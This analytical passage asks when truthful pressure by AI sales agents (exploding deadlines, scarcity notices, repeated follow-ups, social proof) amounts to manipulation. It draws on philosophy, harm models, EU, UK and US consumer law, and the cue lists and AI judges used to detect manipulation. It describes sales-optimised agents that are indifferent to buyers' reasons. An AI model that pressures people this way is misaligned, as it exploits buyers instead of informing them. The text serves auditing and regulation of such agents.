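She might also persuade herself at the last moment that signing is best. Strictly, this isn't akrasia. If tiredness changed her mind, she has still made a mistake on this account, but the mistake is a faulty belief about what is best, and an auditor would have to show that her reasons hadn't changed. Noggle is cautious about akrasia in the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that it remains to be seen whether this central claim of his theory will prove convincing, and refers readers to pages in Cohen's 2025 book.

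### The exploding offer and the sensible buyer

A buyer who makes no mistakes will accept the exploding offer, since signing was worth 60 to her and searching only 45. Barnhill's draft makes a useful distinction here between manipulating a person, which means causing her to respond in a less than ideal way, and manipulating a situation so that the ideal response is the one the manipulator wants. In her example of the second kind, a parent who is discussing a camping trip with a reluctant partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go. They cheer, and the partner gives in so as not to disappoint them, which may well be the right thing to do once the children are cheering. Barnhill says she has no single account that covers both kinds, and she sets the camping example aside.

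An exploding offer manipulates the situation in the same way, because the seller makes it sensible to sign at once. If only manipulating the person counts as manipulation, the pressure versions of Deadline and Final offer don't qualify, and anyone who objects to them needs a different reason.

Real deadlines also produce mistakes. The broadband customer already knew about the 20-minute limit when she said she would rather sleep on it, and she signed a few minutes later. She acted against her judgement if she still thought she should wait, but not if she had reconsidered the £10 a month and decided it was worth having. An auditor could ask her which was true, though she might not know.

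Noggle's definition is also difficult to apply because it concerns what the manipulator attempts, and an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each sale gains as much from a buyer who signs for good reasons as from one who signs by mistake. Klenk makes a similar point about a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat it, and their choosing it for poor reasons is at most a side effect he accepts. Under the full causal definition of intention, a sales-maximising agent would still intend any mistake that makes a sale more likely. But that definition treats an agent's reward as its goal, and many people doubt that an AI system intends anything.

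The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to deal with this doubt. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, that AI systems without intent can't manipulate, or that they manipulate in a looser sense. We could also blame the designer for not taking enough care to keep the system from behaving manipulatively. Klenk resolves the doubt by defining manipulation as a lack of concern, which a system can have without intending anything.

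### Choosing a message because it works

According to Klenk, influence is manipulative when the influencer aims to be effective but doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. The first condition excludes accidental influence. A fraudster who writes to a parent in the voice of a distressed child may have no particular wish to cause a false belief. He uses the message because it brings in money, and would use something else if that worked better. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but changed the word to indifference because manipulators often plan very carefully, even though they don't care whether the other person sees any reasons.

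According to Klenk, a means of influence reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do so because she recognises them. A picture or a show of emotion can do this without a formal argument. The graphic photographs of diseased lungs that caused trouble for other definitions can therefore count as non-manipulative, provided someone chose them to help smokers understand the danger.

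This account suits systems that companies optimise for sales. Klenk's example is automated A/B testing, in which software tries different designs on visitors and adopts the winning design, even if that design is a dark pattern. The website's owner didn't try to trick anybody, but nothing in the process checked whether the design helped visitors see reasons to buy. Klenk adds that we can consider a design's function instead of anyone's intentions. If a message's function is to produce a purchase and does not include revealing reasons, the message is manipulative.

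Javo's engineers trained a seller agent on which messages preceded progress towards a sale, which resembles A/B testing on a larger scale. The constraints they added show some concern for accuracy, but a model can avoid every falsehood and still choose among true sentences only by how well they sell.

The account therefore requires neither malice nor a mistake by the buyer. An agent that sends eight follow-ups whether or not it has anything new to say is indifferent to reasons, whether a buyer gives in against her judgement or sensibly buys to stop the messages. The account treats both buyers as victims of the same behaviour, which seems right. It does not apply to an agent that gives a good new reason in each of eight follow-ups and chose those messages to inform the buyer, although many people would still find eight messages excessive.

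### Two conditions and a Vulcan

Klenk also attempts a more exact version, using two conditional statements about the influencer:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. If the influencer had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to the person.

An influencer who fails to meet either condition is manipulating.

The Scarcity pair shows how the first condition works. Suppose an agent tells a buyer who needs an installation this week that three slots are left. If it would have said the same thing had she not needed one, it didn't choose the sentence for the reason it revealed, and it manipulated her even though the news was useful. An agent that would have kept quiet did nothing wrong. The same harmless conversation can therefore count as advocacy or manipulation, depending on what the agent would have said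 if the buyer's needs had been different.

Klenk adds the second condition because of an imaginary case in which you can influence Mr Spock, the perfectly logical Vulcan from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Every proof reveals reasons to Spock, so the first condition has nothing to rule out. Klenk thinks you could still manipulate Spock, since people can use good arguments for bad ends. But the second condition doesn't seem to help, because every proof reveals reasons and would therefore meet it.

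The exploding offer is a problem for both conditions because the seller seems to meet them. If the deadline gave the buyer no reason to hurry, a seller who relied on her good sense would have chosen something else, and the deadline does give her a reason to sign now. Klenk accepts a similar result for coercion, because someone making a threat also has to make sure that the victim has a good reason to comply. However, the wording of his 2024 paper supports the opposite result. Under that wording, if the seller chose a 20-minute limit because it stops buyers from comparing offers, the seller was not trying to reveal reasons, and the pressure versions of Deadline and Final offer count as manipulation. The two results conflict because the seller has created one reason while preventing the buyer from discovering others.

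Klenk suggests that researchers could turn his account into a causal model. Roughly, they would look for situations in which the influencer could have used a means that revealed reasons and chose one that didn't. He leaves the model itself to future work, along with a fuller explanation of what revealing reasons involves. One way to start would be with a simple difference between two probabilities:

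P(agent uses the tactic | it gives this buyer a reason) − P(agent uses the tactic | it gives her none).

A result near 0 would suggest that the agent's use of the tactic doesn't depend on whether the tactic reveals a reason, and a result near 1 would suggest that it depends heavily on this.

### Comparing suited and unsuited buyers

An auditor who can't inspect an agent's training could look for indifference in its behaviour. Suppose the auditor writes 200 conversations with simulated broadband customers. In half, the contract suits the customer, who works from home and pays too much for a slow connection. In the other half it plainly doesn't, because the customer is moving abroad in four months and the contract lasts two years. Every customer explains their situation, then hesitates in the same words. The auditor counts the conversations that contain any of the tactics from the pressure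 versions of the test pairs.

If the agent applies pressure in 80% of conversations with suited customers and 80% of those with unsuited customers, it is probably indifferent to whether they have reason to buy. It isn't indifferent if the rate for unsuited customers is only 10%. With 100 conversations in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points, so a gap that small would be weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 70 points would be far too large to attribute to chance.

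This comparison is only a proxy for Klenk's criterion, mainly because it tests whether the agent cares if the customer has reasons to buy, whereas Klenk asks whether the agent chose its means in order to show her those reasons. He considers and rejects a version of his account based on whether the influencer cares about a reasonable outcome. Someone who cares about the outcome but not the means, like the cafeteria manager, still seems manipulative to him. The agent with 80% and 10% may be the same kind of paternalist, pushing people hard into contracts that are good for them.

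The figures can also mislead about the agent's concern for customers. An agent might press unsuited customers less only because they are harder to sell to, or because they cancel within two weeks and cost it the commission. The auditor could control for this by making both groups equally likely to give in and preventing anyone from cancelling. If the figures are equal, the agent might not have understood that moving abroad makes a two-year contract a bad idea. The auditor could check by asking the same model, in a separate conversation with no instruction to sell, which customers should sign.

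A comparison closer to Klenk's first condition would keep the product suitable for everyone and vary only whether the tactic gives the customer a reason. For Scarcity, half the customers would need an installation this week. If the agent mentioned the three slots to 80% of each half, the difference between the two probabilities would be 0. For Persistence, the agent would have new information for half of those who refused. For Repetition, half the customers would ask for a reminder of the saving and the rest would ask about the cancellation fee. The comparison doesn't work for Deadline or Final offer, because a limit that the seller imposes gives every customer a reason to hurry.

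Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system says with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An auditor could give a model the same conversation twice, instructing it to close the sale in one run and to help the customer see the relevant considerations in the other. Large differences would be suspicious, but a vigorous advocate would also differ from a neutral adviser by leaving out most of the case against buying. The auditor would have to ignore differences due to advocacy and look for messages that gave the customer no reasons at all, such as a third reminder of the countdown.

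### Lawyers and commission sellers

A barrister defending a client she privately thinks is guilty chooses the arguments most likely to persuade the jury. A car salesman on commission mentions fuel economy to one customer and acceleration to another, depending on what each seems to like. If manipulation means choosing what works without ultimately caring about reasons, both routinely manipulate people in their work, even when everything they say is true and relevant.

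Klenk accepts something close to this. He describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. He counts this as manipulation. Applied in the same way to a seller agent that maximises sales, the account would flag all twelve test conversations, because the agent offers even the honest price comparison to produce a purchase. In his 2024 paper, Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, and says this would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

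One possible reply is that manipulation isn't always wrong. On Klenk's view, someone either manipulates or doesn't, but manipulation is wrong only where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. Jurors know that a barrister is arguing for one side, and the other side has a barrister too. Cohen takes a related view, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, and that how manipulative an influence is depends partly on how far it departs from what people expect in the situation. Shoppers, for example, expect a salesman to praise his cars. This reply may be correct, but it doesn't much help a company that wants to check its agent, because even if every message counts as manipulation, the company still needs to know which ones the norms of selling allow.

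The definition can also narrow what the influencer has to care about. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past, and that she manipulates nobody as long as she chose the poster to reveal reasons. By this standard, a seller who wants the commission and has no interest in the customer's life isn't manipulating her, provided he wants her to buy because she sees why she should. Many good salespeople probably meet this standard, but an agent trained only to make sales doesn't, because nothing in its training distinguishes a customer who saw why she should buy from one who gave up.

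The reply that seems most useful for seller agents relies on the first of Klenk's two conditions and on what advocates would do if they ran out of good arguments. A barrister can't keep the jury in the room until they agree with her, and a judge will stop her from introducing irrelevant evidence. She may want to win by any means, but the rules of the court limit her to methods that mostly reveal reasons. A developer could impose a similar limit by adding a second program that blocks any message without a new, relevant reason for the buyer. The agent could then choose whichever remaining message sold best. If a message had revealed no reason, the system as a whole would have chosen a different one, so the system would meet the condition even though the agent chooses messages only by how well they sell.

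Klenk might not accept this, since it would also clear his politician if something reliably stopped her from using bad arguments. But it gives reasonable results for most of the test pairs. The second program would allow one-sided arguments, the renewal figure and a single follow-up with news, but block the eight empty follow-ups and repeating the saving instead of answering. It could block the remark about installation slots if the buyer had said she was in no hurry. It would allow the renewal figure even when the agent cited it to make refusing feel odd, because the figure is evidence whatever the agent's purpose. It would also allow the 20-minute limit, because the limit gives the buyer a very good reason to sign before looking elsewhere.

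## Harm, the cost of refusing, and the law on aggressive selling

Even a buyer with a very good reason to sign within 20 minutes may complain that the limit left her worse off. Judging the tactic by the harm it does avoids having to establish what she believed, how well she reasoned or what the seller agent was trying to do, but it requires deciding what to compare her position with.

### Worse off than what?

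Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. They turn this into a formula for causal models. Let U be her utility after what the agent actually did, and U* the utility she would have had if the agent had taken some default action instead. Then

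expected harm = average of max(0, U* − U),

expected benefit = average of max(0, U − U*).

The benefit minus the harm is the ordinary difference in expected utility, so two actions with the same expected utility can differ in how much harm they do. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive. The first kills no one, but half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered untreated, so the second's expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

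We can run the same calculation on the exploding offer from earlier. The offer is worth 60 to the buyer, the rival's deal is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and finding out costs her 5. Because the offer is about to lapse, she takes the 60.

| Compared with | If the rival's deal is worth 100 | If it is worth 0 | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal with anyone | 60 better off | 60 better off | 0 | 60 |
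| No offer from this seller, so that she tries the rival | 35 worse off | 65 better off | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| The same offer, left open | 35 worse off | 5 better off | 17.5 | 2.5 |

She is 60 better off than with no deal and, on average, 15 worse off than with an offer that stays open. A company defending its agent would choose the first comparison and report no harm, while a consumer organisation would choose the second.

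The middle row's comparison would count some honest selling as harmful, though it looks like a fair compromise because it assumes that the seller owed the buyer nothing. Suppose another seller makes an offer worth 92 and leaves it open. Searching would be worth only 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 92 − 5 = 91, so the buyer sensibly signs without looking further. If this seller had never spoken to her, half the time she would have found the rival's better deal and ended up 3 better off. The expected harm is therefore 1.5, although the seller only made a very good offer. Comparing each offer with the same offer without the tactic avoids this false positive and seems the best default for judging pressure. A company could still reply that it would never have made the offer without the deadline.

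Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and treat the choice as part of the question being asked. In one of their examples, a clerk who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs has harmed him if he had already paid for them, but otherwise has only failed to benefit him. They count this flexibility as a strength of the definition, because no single default suits every situation. In medicine there is often an obvious default, such as a placebo or the standard treatment, but in a sale the two sides want different ones.

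*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition that uses a default level of utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and causes this outcome instead of a better one. This definition also needs a baseline, because the exploding offer is harmless if we set the level at 0 but harmful if we set it at 75, the value of searching with the offer open.

The choice of baseline matters less for Final offer. In the earlier example, the deal was equally likely to be worth 100 or −40, and the price expired before the buyer could ask an adviser which it was. A buyer who accepts anyway loses 40 half the time, so her expected harm is 20 even compared with no deal.

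A company might also argue that a competitor would have hurried the buyer into an equally poor contract the next day. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar excuse, in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without Alice shows no harm. They correct this by keeping Eve's behaviour as it actually was, meaning that she robs nobody, and counting only the direct effect of what Alice did. An auditor can likewise keep the competitor's behaviour as it actually was, meaning that it sold the buyer nothing, and count only the direct effect of the company's own selling.

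A developer could build the calculation into training by subtracting a penalty for harm from the agent's reward. Compared with an open offer, the deadline in the exploding offer raises expected sales from 0.5 to 1 and expected harm by 17.5. A penalty of more than 0.5 ÷ 17.5, or about 0.03 sales per unit of harm, would remove the agent's incentive to set the deadline. But the developer would need to know what the contract was worth to the buyer and what she would have found elsewhere, which companies rarely know.

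### Threats and lapsing offers

Philosophers who write about coercion have the same trouble with baselines. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Compared with that baseline, a threat would leave someone who refuses worse off, and an offer would leave someone who accepts better off.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on whether "expected" means what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. In another example, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict for money now says the addict must beat someone up to get them.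 This is a threat compared with what the addict predicts, although the dealer has no duty to supply drugs. Nozick suggested comparing the proposal with whichever of the two expected courses of events the recipient would prefer.

Suppose three companies' agents all say "£28 if you sign in the next 20 minutes, £32 after that." The first company promised the customer by letter that she could have the £28 price until Friday, so its agent is threatening to take away something she is entitled to. The second has always charged £32 and never promised anything less, so its agent is only setting a deadline on an offer. The third charged everyone £28 for years and raised its standard price this morning so that it could present £28 as a discount. Its customers could reasonably predict that the £28 price would continue, but they had no right to it. By Nozick's suggestion, the third agent is making a threat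 because the customer would prefer the old price to continue.

Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, instead based the distinction on what the recipient has a right to. By that test, the third company threatens nobody. Wertheimer also required that the victim have no reasonable alternative to complying. Even the customer with the letter has alternatives, such as staying with her present supplier, so the first company breaks its promise to her but does not coerce her.

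A definition based on rights is of little use to a developer who must first decide which rights buyers have. But some of those rights are easy to look up. An auditor can check a letter, contract or advertised closing date without deciding any philosophical question, and can forbid the agent to shorten a period the company has already promised.

### A price on refusing

Persistence harms buyers whether or not it succeeds. Compared with being left alone, the woman in the earlier example loses 3 units if she gives in at once and 4 if she refuses all eight messages. A company that studies only its sales and returns won't detect the larger loss. In the earlier calculation, about two-thirds of buyers refused all eight messages, so most of the total harm falls on people who bought nothing.

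Even one follow-up with new information makes the buyer refuse again, so imposing that burden can't be enough to condemn an agent. An agent applies pressure when it repeatedly makes her refuse without offering her anything useful in return, and she can stop the messages by buying. Messages that would continue after a purchase are a nuisance, but they give her no reason to buy.

If a customer is entitled to be left alone, a sales agent that will stop only if she buys is in effect threatening her. Customers in the EU have that right, because the General Data Protection Regulation lets people object to direct marketing at any time and requires the company to stop when they do. On Wertheimer's account, the threat becomes coercion only if she has no reasonable alternative to buying. Blocking the sender is a reasonable alternative when it takes a few seconds and she loses nothing she needs. But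 a customer whose connection has failed, and who has to sit through the same sales pitch each time she tries to book an engineer, may not have one, because blocking the company would also cut her off from the repair.

The concept of coercion is therefore too narrow to cover most persistent selling, for much the same reason Cohen gave about doctors and drug representatives. The cost of refusing is still worth limiting when it falls well short of coercion, and consumer law provides a way to limit it.

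### The European test for aggressive selling

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has separate rules for misleading and aggressive practices, so a seller can break the second set while telling the truth. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it meets all of these conditions:

- the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence,
- this significantly impairs, or is likely to impair significantly, the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, and
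- it causes her, or is likely to cause her, to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists what courts must consider, including timing, location and persistence, threatening language, obstacles to leaving a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

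The Court of Justice of the EU considered something close to the Deadline pair in *Orange Polska* (2019). A Polish telecoms company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts, and customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself, provided that customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It could become aggressive if the courier added pressure, for instance by saying that anyone who delayed would get less favourable terms later. The court did not require that statement to be false. The broadband agent's "I can't offer it again" is similar, but a customer can close a chat window more easily than she can send away a courier at her door. A court might therefore doubt that the company has any power over her.

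Under the legal standard, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Such a person would ignore an irrelevant shortage, so the standard makes pressure that relies on mistakes harder to condemn. It is less of an obstacle to condemning exploding offers, which change careful buyers' decisions too. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about a lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. That gives regulators more room to argue that scarcity and social proof distort choices, but they still have to show that they do.

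The Directive requires none of this for the practices on its blacklist, so a regulator need not show any effect on a consumer's decision. One entry covers *falsely* stating that a product or its terms will be available for only a very limited time, to get an immediate decision and leave consumers too little time for an informed choice. The 20-minute discount has that purpose, but the entry doesn't cover it because its deadline is real. Another entry covers persistent and unwanted solicitation by phone, email or other remote media, whether or not the messages are true. A third prohibits explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if she doesn't buy. Since this may well be true, European law already prohibits at least one statement purely because of the pressure it puts on the consumer.

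| Pair | Rule most likely to cover the pressure version | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Blacklist entry on unwanted solicitation | Strong, because nobody has to prove an effect |
| Repetition | Misleading omission, because the agent withholds the cancellation fee | Strong if the fee matters and she can't readily find it |
| Deadline | Aggressive practice | Arguable after *Orange Polska* |
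| Final offer | Aggressive practice | Arguable, but the Directive doesn't protect business buyers |
| Scarcity | General ban on unprofessional practices that distort decisions | Weak, because a circumspect buyer would not hurry |
| Social proof | The same general ban | Weak, because the figure is relevant evidence |

None of these rules is likely to cover an advocacy version, so the Directive produces fewer false positives than most of the philosophical definitions. This is partly because it leaves courts to interpret words such as "significantly" and "persistent" afterwards. A developer writing an agent's instructions can't wait for a court to rule on each conversation.

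Repetition is easier to class as misleading under the rules on misleading practices than under any definition of deception based on false belief. A trader can mislead by omitting, hiding or delaying information that a consumer needs, so an agent that answers a question about the fee by mentioning the saving again may break the rules even if it hasn't created a false belief.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

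On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Directive and apply directly in every member state. It carries over the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and adds new ones for digital selling. The proposal is not yet law. According to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure in early December, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

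Article 10 of the draft EU Digital Fairness Act would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply to every trader with an online interface. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the interface may be visual or auditory, so the article could plausibly cover an AI sales agent's chat or voice. Because the prohibition uses the word "manipulate", courts would face the same disagreements philosophers have about what counts as manipulation.

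The new blacklist of dark patterns would be more specific. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts ten dark patterns among 52 practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Most of the publicity concerned fake claims, such as "only 1 left" when there are plenty. According to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, a draft leaked to Euronews shortly before publication also listed repeated low-stock warnings during checkout, repeated pressure to change a choice the consumer has already made, and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Unlike the draft's entry on availability and popularity, these three entries were not limited to false or unqualified claims.

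Entries worded like that would cover several of the test pairs without any inquiry into beliefs or intentions. An agent that kept mentioning the three installation slots, or that went back to a customer eight times after she had said no, would break the rules even if every message was true. Mentioning the slots once would remain lawful, even to the buyer who doesn't need one. The entries don't mention real deadlines, so a regulator would have to challenge the 20-minute discount under the general provisions. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) says businesses with "honest scarcity messaging" have little to fear, which seems right for a plain notice but less safe for one that an agent repeats until the customer gives in.

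Article 34 of the proposal would also let a court or regulator require a business to show how a practice is designed, how it operates and how it affects consumers, and count a refusal against it. An investigator might then learn which messages a company rewarded in training, which earlier tests could only infer from an agent's behaviour. The consumer organisation BEUC asked for more in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It wanted businesses to have to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct, and consumers to be protected from unfair practices regardless of the harm they may cause. The second request would avoid the problem of choosing a baseline.

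The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital interfaces. Quick updates are useful for regulating seller agents because an optimised agent can find a lawful substitute for any listed tactic. The proposal's rules specific to AI agents mostly concern software that concludes contracts for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers could decide which of those contracts need their confirmation, and an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract would have to disclose the payment and ask the consumer first.

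### Significant harm under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but its threshold is much higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

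Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, relies on relevant and accurate information, and supports a person's ability to evaluate that information and choose freely. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The guidelines describe manipulation as often covert and as exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. The 20-minute discount falls between these descriptions because the agent states the limit openly and accurately, but the limit prevents the customer from comparing the offer with others.

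The guidelines also deal with systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which would matter for an agent that learned its tactics from sales data. But a broadband contract that saves a customer £10 a month causes no significant harm by any ordinary standard, and probably none of the twelve test conversations would break Article 5(1)(a). An agent that used the same tactics to sell someone a ruinous loan might break it. Because the prohibition requires significant harm, it excludes ordinary advertising and almost all high-pressure selling of everyday products.

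### American and British rules

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the Commission accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which could matter for an agent that talks to thousands of buyers a day. It is harder to show that buyers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, because they can usually refuse a bad contract. The statement's example of overt coercion is a seller who takes apart a home appliance for inspection and won't reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract.

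More specific American rules apply to calls. The Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits calling people repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them, and calling them again after they have asked a company to stop. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices, so callers generally need prior consent to use them. Neither rule applies to an agent that types in a chat window.

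Britain replaced its version of the EU rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The Act still covers harassment, coercion and undue influence, and its blacklist still includes false time limits and persistent unwanted solicitation. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide, without going to court, that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A broadband company therefore has more reason to worry about borderline tactics than it did before.

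### Letting the buyer change her mind

A cooling-off right lets a buyer cancel after signing without giving a reason, so nobody has to decide whether the agent pressured them. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by phone or on the doorstep, and Britain has a similar rule. Since June 2026, EU traders who sell through a website or app have also had to let buyers withdraw there.

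In the exploding-offer example, free withdrawal cancels the effect of the deadline. The buyer can sign at once, look at the rival afterwards and withdraw if the rival's deal is better. This is worth 75 to her, the same as an offer that stays open. The same approach works for Final offer, since she can sign, pay for advice and withdraw if the adviser says the deal is bad.

Withdrawing usually takes some effort. If the time and annoyance are as bad for her as losing *c*, signing first and searching later is worth 75 − 0.5*c*, because she withdraws only when the rival's deal turns out well. That beats keeping the 60 as long as *c* is less than 30. If *c* is more than 30, she never looks at the rival's deal, and the deadline is as effective as before. A company could therefore make its 20-minute limit effective again by making withdrawal tedious, which is why rules on cancellation matter to the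 law on aggressive selling.

The calculation also assumes that she keeps looking after she signs, and many people probably don't. The legal scholar Jeff Sovern reported in 2014 that buyers rarely used cooling-off rights, based on a survey of American businesses. Some buyers must have been content with what they bought, but sellers have also found ways to discourage cancellation. Cialdini describes door-to-door companies that reduced cancellations by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves, since people tend to stand by what they have written. A seller agent could do something similar by asking a buyer to type out why the contract suits her.

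The right to cancel can also help an agent apply pressure. "You can cancel within 14 days" is true and relevant, but it is also a good way to get someone to sign when they wanted more time to think. It serves the customer only if they still think the purchase over before the period ends.

A compulsory pause before the contract begins avoids the problem of inertia, because a buyer who does nothing has no contract. In *Compass Banca*, the Italian competition authority had wanted seven days between the customer's signing of the loan and of the insurance. The Court of Justice held that an authority may require a period for reflection once it has found a practice aggressive or unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well. Because that finding must come first, this remedy still requires a definition of an unfair practice. A pause for every sale would remove that need, but it would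 also delay the customer who needs an installation this week.

Cooling-off rights have many gaps. In the EU they exclude made-to-order goods and hotel bookings for particular dates, among other things, and a customer who asks for a service to start early and then withdraws must pay for what she has used. According to Legal 500, a directive the Commission proposed alongside the Digital Fairness Act would replace withdrawal with a one-month cancellation right for some audio and video subscriptions. The American federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, but only for sales at home or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, and it doesn't cover sales made entirely online or by phone.

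The right to withdraw also gives incomplete protection against persistent messages. A woman who signed to stop the messages can withdraw, but the agent may then start writing to her again, so she needs a right to stop the messages too. A buyer who refused all eight messages has no contract to cancel, even though she lost more in the earlier example than the woman who gave in.

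## How lists of manipulative cues and AI judges label truthful pressure

A company that has defined manipulation still has to apply the definition to more conversations than its staff could read. Evaluators usually turn the definition into a list of manipulative cues, which are features of a message, such as an appeal to guilt, that they count as signs of manipulation. They define each cue briefly and give a few examples. A language model acting as a judge then marks the cues in each message, and the evaluators compare a sample of its marks with those of human readers.

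A list of cues can leave out parts of the definition of manipulation it is based on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The Google DeepMind team then chose eight cues from its earlier work, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning (blaming or running down an out-group), inducing doubt in one's environment, inducing doubt in one's own perception, false promises, social conformity pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. None of the eight definitions mentions deliberately circumventing anyone's reasoning. This is understandable, since a judge can see a message but not the agent's intent.

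### Whether a cue has to be false

The definition of "false urgency or scarcity" covers pressuring someone to decide or act by "emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity", which a seller can do with a real deadline. A judge that follows this definition will probably flag the broadband agent's 20-minute discount, but one that goes by the cue's name will clear it because the deadline is real. Social conformity pressure can also be truthful. It means creating pressure to follow the norms of a person, a group or society, and a true percentage can do that as well as a false one. Other cues on the list do depend on accuracy. A false promise offers a reward that is highly unlikely to materialise, and an appeal to fear exaggerates a real danger or invents one.

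*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents a longer list as part of a taxonomy called PUPPET, with 17 tactics in three families that work through emotion, attention and social norms. The scarcity tactic emphasises limited availability or urgency to trigger a fear of missing out, and the bandwagon tactic emphasises popularity to pressure people to conform. Both can be truthful. The bandwagon example is only a remark that something is a popular trend on social media, with no hint that refusing would be odd. One example of the framing tactic is "You'll save a lot of money", so a judge that followed the examples closely could flag even the broadband agent's price comparison.

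The full PUPPET taxonomy treats manipulation as the pursuit of a hidden objective that the user hasn't agreed to, and contrasts this with openly arguing for something. Its second stage assesses whether the influence is wrong, given the user's vulnerability, how easily she could reverse the decision and how much power the other side has. An agent that introduces itself as a salesman hides much less than the manipulation the taxonomy describes, although Shen and colleagues don't require every feature to be present. These distinctions are lost if a judge's instructions include only the taxonomy's list of 17 tactics.

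Something similar happens in *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), a set of test websites for AI agents that browse and shop. Its definition of a dark pattern requires an intent to deceive or manipulate, which is meant to exclude ordinary advertising. But the warnings that Cuvin and colleagues wrote for the models describe how a pattern looks rather than the intent behind it. One covers messages about other users' purchases or views, whether "real or fabricated". Another covers low-stock messages, which it describes as sometimes inaccurate. The countdown timer warning refers to offers that often remain valid after the timer runs out, so it is unclear whether it also covers a timer that really ends an offer.

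The table applies each list literally to the two pairs in which the agent uses the same fact for advocacy and for pressure.

| List | Scarcity, advocacy | Scarcity, pressure | Social proof, advocacy | Social proof, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's cues, by name | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flagged if the purpose is clear |
| DeepMind's cues, by definition | Flagged if the news counts as pressure | Flagged | Passes | Flagged if the purpose is clear |
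| PUPPET's tactics | Probably flagged | Flagged | Probably flagged | Flagged |
| DECEPTICON's warnings | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

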